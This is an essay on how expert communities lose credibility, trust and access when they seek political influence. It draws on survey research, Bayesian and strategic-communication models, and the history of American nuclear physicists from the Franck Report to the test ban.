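# When expert communities seek political influence: what it costs their credibility, and what this means for AI safety researchers

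## What expert authority rests on and how it can be lost

Governments rely on experts for judgements that officials cannot make alone, such as how fast a disease will spread or what a chemical does to the atmosphere. Many of these experts also have views about what the government should do. When they press those views, they rely on people's trust in their science, and they may weaken that trust. C. Everett Koop, Surgeon General of the United States in the 1980s, personally opposed abortion and came under political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds as well. Koop refused, Peter Haas writes in *Introduction* (1992), an essay on expert networks in world politics. Giving in might have helped a cause Koop believed in, but it would have meant presenting a moral conviction as a medical finding.

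Koop risked losing credibility, trust and legitimacy, which are easily confused. Credibility is how far an audience believes what a speaker says on a subject. Trust goes further than credibility. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) tie it to dependence and risk, because people who trust an expert rely on someone whose work they cannot check and may be harmed if that person is wrong or lying. A group has legitimacy when the people affected by a decision accept that the group has a rightful say in it.

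Each of these can be lost while the others remain. A town may believe a hydrologist's estimate of flood risk, and trust the hydrologist, but still deny that hydrologists should decide which streets to clear. Haas notes a more general complaint, that handing decisions to specialists narrows the public's access to power. This complaint applies even when the specialists are right. Conversely, people may accept a central bank's right to set interest rates but disbelieve its forecasts. And if a tobacco company's chemist admits a hazard, people who would never rely on the chemist for advice will probably believe that one admission.

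Some survey evidence also shows a gap between how much people trust scientists and how much decision power they would give them. In *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024) asked 2,780 Americans to rate four kinds of scientist each. Respondents then imagined a pressing national problem and divided 100 points of decision power among seven parties, including politicians, other citizens, themselves and the scientist in question. Zoologists scored 5.48 out of 7 for trust and received 21.7 points. Epidemiologists scored slightly lower on trust, at 5.34, but received 33.6 points. Economists were near the bottom for trust, at 4.28, but still received more points than zoologists. The task is only a rough guide to legitimacy because it didn't name the problem. Some respondents may have had the pandemic in mind, or may have thought zoologists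 irrelevant.

One well-known account of scientific advice treats relevance as a separate requirement. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash and colleagues argued that efforts to put science to use work better when they raise salience (relevance to the people who must decide), credibility and legitimacy together. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on how volcanologists communicate danger. That paper applies legitimacy to the process behind a piece of advice as well as to the advice. So a correct warning can still fail if the people it affects think that the wrong group produced it, or produced it in private.

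### What people judge in an expert

Laypeople can seldom check a scientific claim, so they judge the person who makes it. Aristotle thought a persuasive speaker needed practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will, and modern psychologists have reached a similar view. Hendriks and colleagues had German volunteers rate a science blogger on pairs of opposite adjectives, and the answers fell into three groups: expertise, integrity (honesty and adherence to scientific standards) and benevolence (good intentions towards other people). Later researchers added openness, meaning a willingness to listen. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) measured all four, and respondents gave scientists 4.02 out of 5 for competence, 3.58 for integrity, 3.55 for benevolence and 3.33 for openness. People who have doubts about scientists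 seem to doubt their character and willingness to listen more than their skill.

Character also appears to matter more than competence. In the American survey, Gligorić and colleagues estimated how strongly each impression was associated with trust, holding the others constant. The coefficient was 0.44 for morality and 0.19 for competence, and the morality coefficient was even larger for some occupations that work on contested subjects, including climatologists. The gap nearly closed when respondents were asked how many points of influence to grant (0.14 for morality and 0.10 for competence). These are correlations from an online sample in one country, so they cannot show that changing perceived morality would change trust.

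An experiment by Hendriks and colleagues comes nearer to showing that. They gave 137 people, mostly young and well educated, a blog post about neurology and six descriptions of its possible author. A neurologist whose colleagues had reported him for withholding findings that contradicted his earlier results scored 4.75 out of 7 for expertise and 2.40 for integrity. One who had pledged to publish all his data scored about 5.9 on both. Doubts about the first man's honesty had therefore also lowered his perceived expertise, by more than a point. A lack of expertise did not damage perceived integrity in the same way. A medical student in his third semester scored 3.80 for expertise but 4.62 for integrity, not far below an eminent professor's 4.99. Readers also barely distinguished self-interest from dishonesty, giving a neurologist accused of releasing an inadequately tested drug for profit 2.41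 for integrity, almost the same score as the one who had withheld findings.

The misconduct in these descriptions was scientific or commercial, and nobody in them campaigned for a law, so the experiment doesn't show whether audiences see political advocacy as a similar fault. But it does suggest that if audiences come to see a campaigning expert as biased, they could stop believing that expert even on technical points that nobody had disputed.

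### Who can withdraw support

Experts answer to three audiences, each with a different power over them. The public can withhold belief and cooperation. People who stop trusting epidemiologists may ignore their advice, and voters can punish politicians who follow it. Politicians and officials control access to meetings, committee seats, budgets and appointments. Haas observes that leaders sometimes seek advice to justify a policy they already want, and that they can use the advice to spread the blame if the policy goes wrong.

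Other scientists decide who counts as an expert. Haas quotes the sociologists Barry Barnes and David Edge, who wrote that anyone hoping to speak for nature "needs a license from the scientific community". Colleagues can revoke that license by contradicting an expert in public or, more quietly, by not inviting the expert onto panels or citing their work. Outsiders who cannot judge the science can still see whether other scientists support it.

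Experts can lose the public's trust and still advise ministers, or lose their access to ministers while the public still trusts them. Attacks by opponents may not harm experts at all, so a hostile speech doesn't prove that they have lost either trust or access. Surveys can show a loss of public trust, and records of appointments, consultations and budgets can show a loss of access.

A legitimacy cost is a loss of credibility, acceptance or access that an expert community suffers because it sought influence. It is hard to show that seeking influence caused a loss, because experts also lose standing when their forecasts fail or their findings threaten an industry, even if they stay silent about policy.

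### How experts gain influence

Haas's essay is still the usual starting point for explaining how experts gain influence. He called the groups that gain it epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Their members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for testing claims, and a policy aim.

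Haas uses shared values to distinguish an epistemic community from a profession. Members of a profession may agree on methods and even share a policy aim, but they lack a shared moral commitment behind it. Economists are a profession, but the Keynesians among them may be an epistemic community, with their own values and programme. Haas proposed that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the international dispute over whaling, for instance, he separates the cetologists, who studied whales, from both the managers of the whaling industry and the environmental lobby opposing them.

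This test is demanding. Elsewhere in the essay, Haas argues that social pressure does not always decide what specialists believe, and he gives examples of a related kind of independence. Atmospheric scientists employed by industry kept to their findings about the ozone layer against their companies' immediate interests. A Catholic priest trained in carbon dating gave evidence against the Turin shroud. Like Koop, they held to their science under pressure, which is different from abandoning a policy campaign because the evidence has turned against it.

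On this account, experts begin to gain influence when leaders are uncertain. Leaders who do not understand a problem cannot tell what their interests are or who their allies will be, so the usual calculations of power offer little guidance. They may not notice how little they know, and it often takes a crisis to break an institution's habits and send officials looking for help. Sometimes the experts cause the shock themselves, with a finding that reaches the news and alarms both the public and the government.

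Expert authority also rests on agreement among the experts. Haas notes that when they split into factions, officials tend to settle the issue on political grounds and give less weight to the technical merits. It is less clear how much agreement a community needs. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) studied the Americans who developed the idea of nuclear arms control. They were one of the most influential groups covered in this literature, but Adler found that they were a collection of factions that shared some common ground against their rivals.

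Experts gain their most durable influence from posts inside government. Those who sit on advisory and regulatory bodies, or who staff ministries and international secretariats, can shape how officials define a problem and which options reach ministers. Haas expected this influence to outlast the crisis that brought the experts in, because officials seldom revisit a decision until something goes wrong.

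Experts can lose influence when these conditions no longer hold. Politicians may form firm views of their own and no longer need experts to tell them where their interests lie. The experts may start to disagree with one another, or a new government may replace them. Haas also reports that, in studies of officials who cooperated across borders on technical matters, senior politicians took over issues as they became more prominent, and the specialist networks faded. An expert community that campaigns for public attention may therefore reduce its own influence by making its issue more prominent.

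Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that researchers had applied the theory of epistemic communities narrowly to scientists and mostly to single cases. Haas had asked for comparisons of countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and of policy before and after the community became active. Without these comparisons, it is hard to know whether the experts persuaded a government or the government picked experts who agreed with it. The theory also deals far more with officials than with the public, so it explains experts' access to government better than it explains their credibility.

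### Four ways to answer a question

Haas describes groups, but a single scientist questioned in public also has to decide how to answer. Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, set out four possible roles in his book *The Honest Broker* and summarises them in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. Suppose a town council asks a coastal geologist whether to build a sea wall. The example and its figures are invented.

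| Role | What the expert does | The geologist's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research and stays out of the decision | Sends a paper on how the local shoreline erodes |
| Science arbiter | Answers the questions that research can settle | "Without a wall, the shore will probably retreat 20 to 40 metres by 2060." |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one option | "Build the wall." |
| Honest broker | Lays out the options and their consequences | "You could build a wall, restore the dunes, buy out the front row of houses or do nothing. Each has these costs, and these people would bear them." |

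The table reflects two disagreements. The first is about whether researchers serve society by simply supplying facts for others to use or by working with the people who need them. The second, as a reviewer in American Scientist explains, is about democracy. In the view Pielke names after James Madison, politics is a contest of interests that scientists join like anyone else. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts should make the choices clear so that others can choose.

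Pielke treats the roles as ideal types, and he doubts that pure scientists exist, except perhaps among some doctoral students in their first months. Which role fits depends on the question. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive and only needs to know where it is heading, so an arbiter is enough. No measurement will settle abortion policy, and when values are in dispute and uncertainty is high, Pielke thinks scientists can only advocate or broker. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from 4S, a society for the social study of science, offers the climate scientist James Hansen as an example of an advocate. Hansen narrows the choice by arguing that solving the climate crisis requires nuclear energy. Pielke thinks committees make better arbiters and brokers than individuals do, because nobody knows everything relevant to a policy and everyone has biases.

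Pielke regards open advocacy as a normal part of democracy, though others dispute whether scientists should engage in it at all. What he calls an issue advocate may campaign for a policy or for a candidate. In a narrower sense, issue advocacy is public support for a policy but not for a party or candidate. An endorsement or donation that shows which party an expert favours is a partisan signal.

What he does warn against is a fifth role, stealth advocacy, in which an expert presents a policy preference as if the science alone required it. The geologist would be doing this by telling the council that the erosion data leave no choice but a wall. The data concern how fast the shore is retreating. They cannot establish that the houses matter more than the beach, which a wall may destroy, or that residents who live inland should help to pay. Institutions can do it as well as individuals. Pielke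 has accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' assessment body (an institution that reports what is known without recommending a policy), of building such assumptions into its analysis, according to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*

He calls stealth advocacy the fastest route to politicising science in a harmful way. He offers no measurement to support that judgement, but it fits what Hendriks and colleagues found about concealment. An audience can allow for an expert's advocacy when it is open. If the expert hides it and someone uncovers it, the audience has grounds to doubt the expert's honesty, and perhaps the erosion figures too.

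The honest broker partly shares this problem, because someone has to decide which options go on the list. Haas, explaining how experts steer officials, quotes Schattschneider: "The definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." A geologist who leaves out the option of buying the front row of houses has in effect argued against it, and the council may never notice.

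## Why audiences discount experts who want a particular outcome

If a town council learns that its geologist wants a sea wall, it has reason to treat the geologist's erosion figures more cautiously, even if it doesn't suspect a lie. A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the speaker would have stayed silent if there were no danger, and people who want action will probably give warnings on weaker evidence than people who have no stake in the matter.

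Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is:

*odds after a warning = odds before it × (chance of a warning if there is danger ÷ chance of a warning if there is none)*

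The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the listener learns nothing.

In an invented example, the residents of a town think there is a 10% chance that a chemical in their water is dangerous. A toxicologist with no stake in the answer warns about 90% of dangerous chemicals and about 10% of safe ones. This expert is nine times as likely to warn about a dangerous chemical as a safe one, so a warning moves the residents' odds of danger from 1:9 to 9:9, or 50%. A second toxicologist, who campaigns for stricter water rules, warns about 95% of dangerous chemicals and 50% of safe ones. This expert is only 1.9 times as likely to warn about a dangerous chemical, so the same warning raises the residents' belief to about 17%.

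A campaigner misses fewer dangers than a neutral expert but raises more false alarms, which damage the campaigner's credibility. Even an honest person can raise many false alarms, because anyone who thinks that poisoning a town is far worse than replacing some pipes unnecessarily ought to warn on slight evidence. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, treat bias and untrustworthiness as separate perceptions, each with its own effect on persuasion. This complicates Pielke's defence of open advocacy. Openness may protect an expert's reputation for honesty, but an audience that takes the advocacy into account will believe the expert less.

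Adding more advocates helps less than one might expect. Three campaigning toxicologists who reached their judgements independently and all warned about the chemical would raise belief to 43%, still less than one neutral expert would. Colleagues who share a cause and read the same studies have not reached their judgements independently, so a long list of signatures on an open letter may be little more persuasive than the first few.

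For residents who cannot check the toxicology themselves, what they know about the speaker is part of the evidence. Logic textbooks traditionally treat it as a fallacy to judge an argument by the person who makes it, but *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, a paper on how people weigh sources and messages together, describes a growing body of work that rejects this as a general rule.

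### When exact claims stop being believable

The example assumes that the campaigner's habits are fixed. A cleverer speaker would choose words knowing that the audience makes allowances, and the audience would know that too. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when each side anticipates the other in this way. In their model, an informed sender reports to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both.

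In a simple case, a hazard's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and an official wants to set precautions at exactly that level. The expert knows the severity but wants precautions 10 points stricter. If the official believed exact numbers, the expert would gain by overstating the severity by 10 points. The official would expect this and subtract 10, so the expert would add more, until the official could not believe any exact figure.

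Vaguer reports can still be credible. Suppose the expert says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 30. An official who hears "low" sets precautions at 15, the middle of the range from 0 to 30, and one who hears "high" sets them at 65. When the severity is exactly 30, the expert wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, and so has no reason to prefer either word. The expert does better by saying "low" when the severity is below 30 and "high" when it is above, so the report is truthful but imprecise.

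With a gap of 10 points, the official can believe at most two grades. If the expert wanted precautions only 1 point stricter, the official could believe up to seven. At 25 points or more, the official should ignore the expert, even though the expert knows the answer and the official wants it. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that the sender reports only which range the truth lies in, and that under some further assumptions the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences get closer.

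An official learns more when an expert who favours strict rules is reassuring than when the same expert is alarmed. "Low" narrows the severity to a band of 30 points, while "high" narrows it only to a band of 70.

Scientists are usually in a better position than this sender, because other people can check some of what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the Crawford and Sobel approach with models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. A published dataset is closer to those models, and the listener worries about what the expert left out. Crawford and Sobel's harsher model better fits an expert's overall judgement, such as that a society has ten years left to act, because nobody else can look that up.

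### Warnings against interest

The campaigning toxicologist's silence is strong evidence that the chemical is safe. If this expert studies the chemical and raises no alarm, the residents' belief in danger should fall from 10% to about 1%, just as it would if the neutral expert stayed silent. A scientist who works for the chemical's manufacturer is in the opposite position. Suppose this scientist warns about only half of all dangerous chemicals and almost never about a safe one.

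| Speaker | Warns if there is danger | Warns if there is none | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Campaigner | 95% | 50% | 17% | 1% |
| Company scientist | 50% | 2% | 74% | 5% |

The company scientist is the least reliable guard of the three, but the most convincing when they do give a warning. The industry scientists who stood by their findings on the ozone layer had this advantage. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the same reasoning, from a 1985 model by Calvert, to foreign policy. A leader can learn more from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation, such as a hawk's advice against a war, than from the same recommendation by a neutral adviser.

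Newspaper endorsements provide some evidence that voters reason like this. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) used daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 American presidential campaigns, with about 32,000 respondents, to compare readers' voting intentions before and after their newspaper endorsed a candidate. They also estimated how likely each paper was to endorse the Democrat, based on its ownership and readership. They estimated a 90% chance that the New York Times would do so in 2000, and that its endorsement of Al Gore won over fewer than 1% of its readers. The Chicago Sun-Times and the Denver Post made endorsements that year that were surprising given these estimates, and won over about 3%.

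These effects are small, and the statistical evidence for them weakened when Knight and Chiang allowed for separate trends among each newspaper's readers. Choosing a president also differs from deciding whether to believe a toxicologist. Still, when Knight and Chiang included both the endorsement and its credibility in the same analysis, only credibility predicted a change in voting intentions.

### How two listeners can draw different conclusions

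So far everyone in the town has agreed about who is a campaigner, but in practice they would disagree. Suppose one resident thinks there is a 10% chance that a toxicologist is a campaigner, and a neighbour with different politics thinks there is a 90% chance. Both start with a 10% belief in danger and hear the same warning from the toxicologist. The resident now thinks danger is 42% likely, and the neighbour thinks it is 19% likely. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and they may agree about the chemistry.

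Rational people can also move in opposite directions on the same evidence. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) found that this cannot happen if both people agree on how the evidence bears on the question, but it can if some further factor affects the evidence and they disagree about that factor. Suppose two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. The one who thinks Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the better player, and the one who thinks Jones is playing white concludes that Jones is.

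Perceived bias among researchers can have the same effect. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and each side became more convinced of its view. Jern and colleagues imagine a supporter, Alice, who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but thinks there is only a 20% chance that experts agree with her. She assumes that studies are right 90% of the time when the expert consensus is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. After reading two conflicting studies, Alice should be about 88% sure. Bob, whose views are the reverse of hers, should go from 20% to 12% sure that the death penalty deters crime. Both become more confident in their views because conflicting results suggest that the research is unreliable, and therefore that the experts, who they think probably disagree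 with them, are wrong.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment's results cannot rule out that people reasoned this way. When they assigned random probabilities to models of this kind, beliefs diverged in roughly 5% to 12% of trials. A partisan signal from experts may therefore change how listeners read every later study from the field. It can even reverse the effect of a message. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (2013) describes how information that lowers a trusting voter's support for a candidate could raise the support of a voter who suspects deception.

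This reasoning can excuse only some polarisation. Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that ordinary Bayesian reasoners can never predict which way their own opinions will move, because they should already have adjusted for any shift they could predict. Yet people often can predict this, for example when they know which kind of community they are about to join.

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, assume that people judge a source by how often it agrees with their own reasoning, which they wrongly take to be unbiased. A small bias can then greatly distort whom they trust. For example, a person's hunches on factual questions might correlate only 0.1 with the truth and 0.05 with conservative doctrine. The hunches would then correlate 0.1 with a perfectly accurate source and 0.05 with a source that merely repeats the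 doctrine, so the person would credit the second source with half the accuracy of the first, even though it contains no information. Hearing a wide range of sources does not necessarily correct this. On this account, a scientific field could lose one side's trust without campaigning, simply because its findings went against that side's hunches.

### A reputation shared by 500 people

Most residents can't tell one toxicologist from another, so they judge each one by what they believe about toxicologists in general. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993 working paper; journal article 1996) models this kind of judgment using corrupt officials and firms that sell goods of uncertain quality. Collective reputation matters in the model because outsiders see only part of each member's record. Outsiders who saw the whole record could ignore the group and judge the person, while members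 whose records were never seen would have no reason to protect the group's name.

Suppose 50 of 500 toxicologists campaign and the other 450 are neutral, with the same habits as before. Residents who cannot tell them apart give each a 10% chance of being a campaigner, and a warning from any of them raises residents' belief in danger to 42%. The neutral experts' warnings have become 8 points less persuasive, though these experts did nothing to cause it. If the campaigners make half of all television appearances, and residents take television as typical of the field, the figure drops to 26%.

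If one more of the 500 starts to campaign in the case without television, the persuasive effect of a warning falls by about 0.14 of a percentage point. The loss is trivial for the campaigner, but all 500 members suffer it, so their combined loss is about 68 points. Any newspaper columns, donations or meetings with ministers go mostly to the campaigner. Each member may therefore find it worthwhile to campaign, even if the field as a whole loses by it.

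A campaigner does not always gain while colleagues share the harm. If the campaign wins a good law, the whole town benefits, while the campaigner may have put up with abuse or lost a job to get it. A campaigner who becomes well known will also lose more credibility personally, because residents will then apply the 17% figure to that person. Shared harm to credibility is therefore a reason to expect too much advocacy only where the gains are private and audiences cannot tell members apart.

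In one version of Tirole's model, a group stays distrusted after the members who misbehaved have left. A single bad period taints so many members' records that outsiders distrust everyone, including newcomers. Because newcomers will face suspicion for years however they behave, they have little to gain from restraint and behave as badly as the older members did. A crackdown that lasts one period changes nothing, because trust takes longer than that to return. Tirole presents this as an example that depends on particular assumptions. It also concerns bribery, which is not comparable to arguing openly for a law, so the model applies to expert advocacy only to the extent that audiences treat advocacy as a reason for distrust.

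A group that controls its own membership can protect its reputation by expelling people, since colleagues see conduct that outsiders miss. Medical and legal regulators can withdraw a practitioner's licence, but most sciences have no formal licence, so scientists rely on informal sanctions. Scientists also try to make individuals easier to tell apart. Many journals require authors to declare their financial interests, and scientists who comment on policy often say that they speak only for themselves. Punishment is risky because colleagues may use it against someone whose unwelcome warning is correct.

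### What the model leaves out

An experiment on political messages suggests that listeners don't care only about accuracy, as the reasoning so far assumes. Bonomi (2024), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, gave American adults a message for or against joining a trade agreement, either alone or with a stance on abortion from the same speaker. Among people who disagreed with the stance on abortion, adding it weakened both trade messages. Support for the agreement was 13 percentage points lower after the favourable message and 20 points higher after the opposing one than when each message came alone. The effect disappeared when Bonomi attributed the two statements to different speakers.

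A Bayesian listener could have a reason for this, since someone with different morals may also have different economic goals. But the same listener should then find a speaker who shares their view of abortion more persuasive. Before learning the speaker's view, the listener's trust has to be an average of what they would give an ally and an opponent, so if it falls on discovering an opponent, it must rise on discovering an ally. Bonomi found a rise of only 2.4 points for the favourable message, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. More elaborate Bayesian models could accommodate the result, but Bonomi prefers an explanation based on identity, in which moral disagreement marks the speaker as a member of a rival group and listeners move away from whatever that group seems to believe.

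The model also leaves out emotion. Residents may act on a weak warning because they are frightened, or reject a strong one because they are angry. The model leaves out attention too, which matters a great deal in politics, because everyone in it hears the neutral expert. If the campaigner reaches a million people and raises their belief by 7 points each, while the neutral expert reaches 10,000 and raises theirs by 40, the campaigner has moved public opinion much further.

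A comparison of speakers also leaves out what people lose when experts say nothing. If toxicologists never commented on drinking water, to protect their credibility, their silence would be uninformative, and residents would still put the chance of danger at 10% even when the chemical was dangerous. The campaigner's warning, though discounted, would have raised that to 17%. Whether a gain of that size now is worth losing some credibility later depends on how much is at stake in each decision.

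Experiments can still test the simplest version of the model. If it is right, a scientist who takes a political position should lose credibility mainly on claims that serve the same cause. A loss that spreads to unrelated subjects would suggest that the audience is reacting to the scientist's identity or simply dislikes them. Scientists who speak against the side people expect them to favour should gain credibility. A scientist who loses credibility with opponents should gain at least some with allies. Evidence that a campaigner rarely raises false alarms should restore much of the lost credibility, whatever the listener thinks of the cause. Any harm to other scientists should shrink when the audience can tell them apart from the one who campaigned.

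## Nuclear physicists: influence inside government and the loss of access

An audience can hear an expert's advocacy and discount it, but a government can also cut the expert off by cancelling a security clearance, closing an advisory office or no longer asking for advice. This is retaliation by patrons, the officials who supply experts with access, money and secret information. American nuclear physicists faced it repeatedly in the three decades after 1945, though they also won some large political victories in those years.

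Before the first atomic bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill during the war and urged them to tell the Soviet Union, then an ally, about the bomb project. He hoped to prevent an arms race. Churchill suggested that Bohr "ought to be confined" (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021).

### Two appeals that failed

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Chicago branch of the Manhattan Project, tried to influence how the United States would first use the bomb. The physicist James Franck chaired the group. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

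They thought this was the better course whether or not other countries would agree to control nuclear weapons. If an agreement was possible, a surprise attack on a city would destroy the trust it needed. If an agreement was impossible, using the bomb early would only start the arms race sooner, and the United States could gain by building a larger lead first. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

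Franck's group said that they did not presume to speak with authority on national policy, but were writing because they knew of a danger that almost nobody else knew about. Five days later, four senior physicists, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, gave the government the opposite advice. Writing as the Scientific Panel in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they said they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They also disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems, although the use of the bomb was one. The Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on atomic policy, sided with the panel on 21 June, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*.

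Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group, then tried to reach President Truman directly. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), signed by Szilard and 69 others, asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went up the chain of command to General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, who disliked Szilard and held it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret, and the Nuclear Museum reports that neither the Secretary nor Truman ever saw it.

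Officials also reacted against the scientists. A military censor inked out parts of the Franck Report. Somebody drew up lists that sorted the signers of Szilard's petition into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date each had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the archives, infers that officials used the lists to punish signers. That is plausible, but the lists don't record what happened to them.

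### The campaign for civilian control

In October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill quickly. The War Department had drafted it, and many scientists feared it would leave nuclear research under military control. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* lists Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer among the scientific leaders who found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Many scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project's site in Tennessee, objected.

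The objectors formed associations at each site and then a national federation, which became the Federation of American Scientists. The standard history is *A Peril and a Hope* (Smith, 1965). The scientists argued that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that there was no effective defence against it, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. The Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to criticise the bill. Time's *The Atomic Age* described scientists who acted like "the world's guilty men" and flooded a House committee with protests. Some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

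They proved to be a formidable lobby, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein (*Liminal 1946*, 2013). Their most important ally was Brien McMahon, a first-term senator who saw a chance to make atomic energy his own issue. By the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support for the Army's bill, and McMahon had introduced a substitute that put a civilian commission in charge. Groves opposed it, partly because it took atomic weapons out of military custody, but Congress passed it in July 1946.

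The scientists were still unpopular with the Army, but Groves could not stop letters to Congress as he had stopped a petition, and the scientists could now speak in public to people who had votes and ambitions of their own. The question of how to organise research was also much closer to their expertise than the question of how to end a war. Haas's condition that experts should agree among themselves does not explain the difference in outcome, since the leading physicists broke with many of their colleagues on both occasions. The scientists won partly because many legislators already thought that military control of a new industry was contrary to American tradition.

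Congress passed a compromise, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians to advise it on science. It also imposed strict secrecy and required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of the Commission's employees. The scientists had won a place inside government, but on terms that made them easy to remove. They had also campaigned for international control of atomic energy, but that effort failed at the United Nations.

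### The Oppenheimer hearing

Some of the campaigners soon came under suspicion. The physicist Edward Condon had advised McMahon's Senate committee while it worked on the bill. In 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee called him one of the weakest links in American atomic security, and in 1954 he lost the security clearance he needed for an industrial job. Jessica Wang, in *American Science in an Age of Anxiety*, used FBI files to reconstruct many cases of this kind. These cases do not show how much the lobbying of 1945 and 1946 contributed to the suspicion, because the same investigators pursued screenwriters and trade unionists who had taken no part in it.

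Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee from 1947 to 1952. In October 1949 the committee advised the government not to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, and Fermi and Isidor Rabi added that such a weapon was "an evil thing considered in any light". Truman ordered its development a few months later. Oppenheimer made a related argument publicly in 1953, writing in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would do little to offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth.

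That December the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. After a closed hearing in the spring of 1954, a three-member board found that he was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb among its reasons. The Commission upheld the decision by four votes to one, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire. It cited his character and his past associations with Communists, but not his opinions about the bomb.

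The security question was real, since Oppenheimer admitted having lied to security officers about a wartime approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the government had known most of this when it cleared him in 1947. He had since given unwelcome advice and made powerful enemies, including the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, so retaliation is a likely explanation for the timing. In 2022 the Energy Department vacated the decision and called the process flawed.

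Working inside government did not protect Oppenheimer. He had supported the Army's bill when younger colleagues were lobbying against it, and had then worked through committees for years. Most of the advice that got him into trouble was confidential.

Oppenheimer lost his access to government but kept the respect of most of his colleagues. Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, had testified against him, saying he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. Many physicists shunned Teller afterwards, but he went on advising the government for decades.

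### Two routes to the test ban

The physicists regained a place near the President after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser, and moved an existing committee of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Uncertainty and a crisis had given the scientists access, as Haas's theory would predict. But Eisenhower also chose which scientists got it. The historian Zuoyue Wang (2015) writes in *Sputnik Moments* that Eisenhower knew Killian's circle was more sympathetic to a nuclear test ban than Teller's.

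The advisers' later agreement with Eisenhower is therefore little evidence that they influenced him, which is the difficulty Cross saw in single cases. Several of the advisers even credited him with teaching them the limits of military technology. But they did change his mind on some questions. For example, Eisenhower at first wanted the Defense Department to run the space programme, and the committee convinced him to create a civilian agency, NASA.

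The advisers contributed to the test ban mainly by helping to start serious negotiations. The talks broke down in 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, but they trained a generation of scientists and diplomats in the technical problems of arms control. The advisers worked in private. In the Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors*, a conversation between two former science advisers, George Kistiakowsky recalled that hardly any scientist with access to secrets spoke publicly about security in those years. He first did so himself in 1963, when the Senate considered the treaty, and he had qualms even though the administration had asked him to testify for it.

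Scientists outside government made bomb testing a public issue. After an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, the British physicist Joseph Rotblat calculated that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity released. Three years later the chemist Linus Pauling launched an appeal against testing. Within two weeks 2,000 American scientists had signed it, and it eventually drew about 11,000 signatures worldwide. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, credits this campaign with helping to bring about the treaty.

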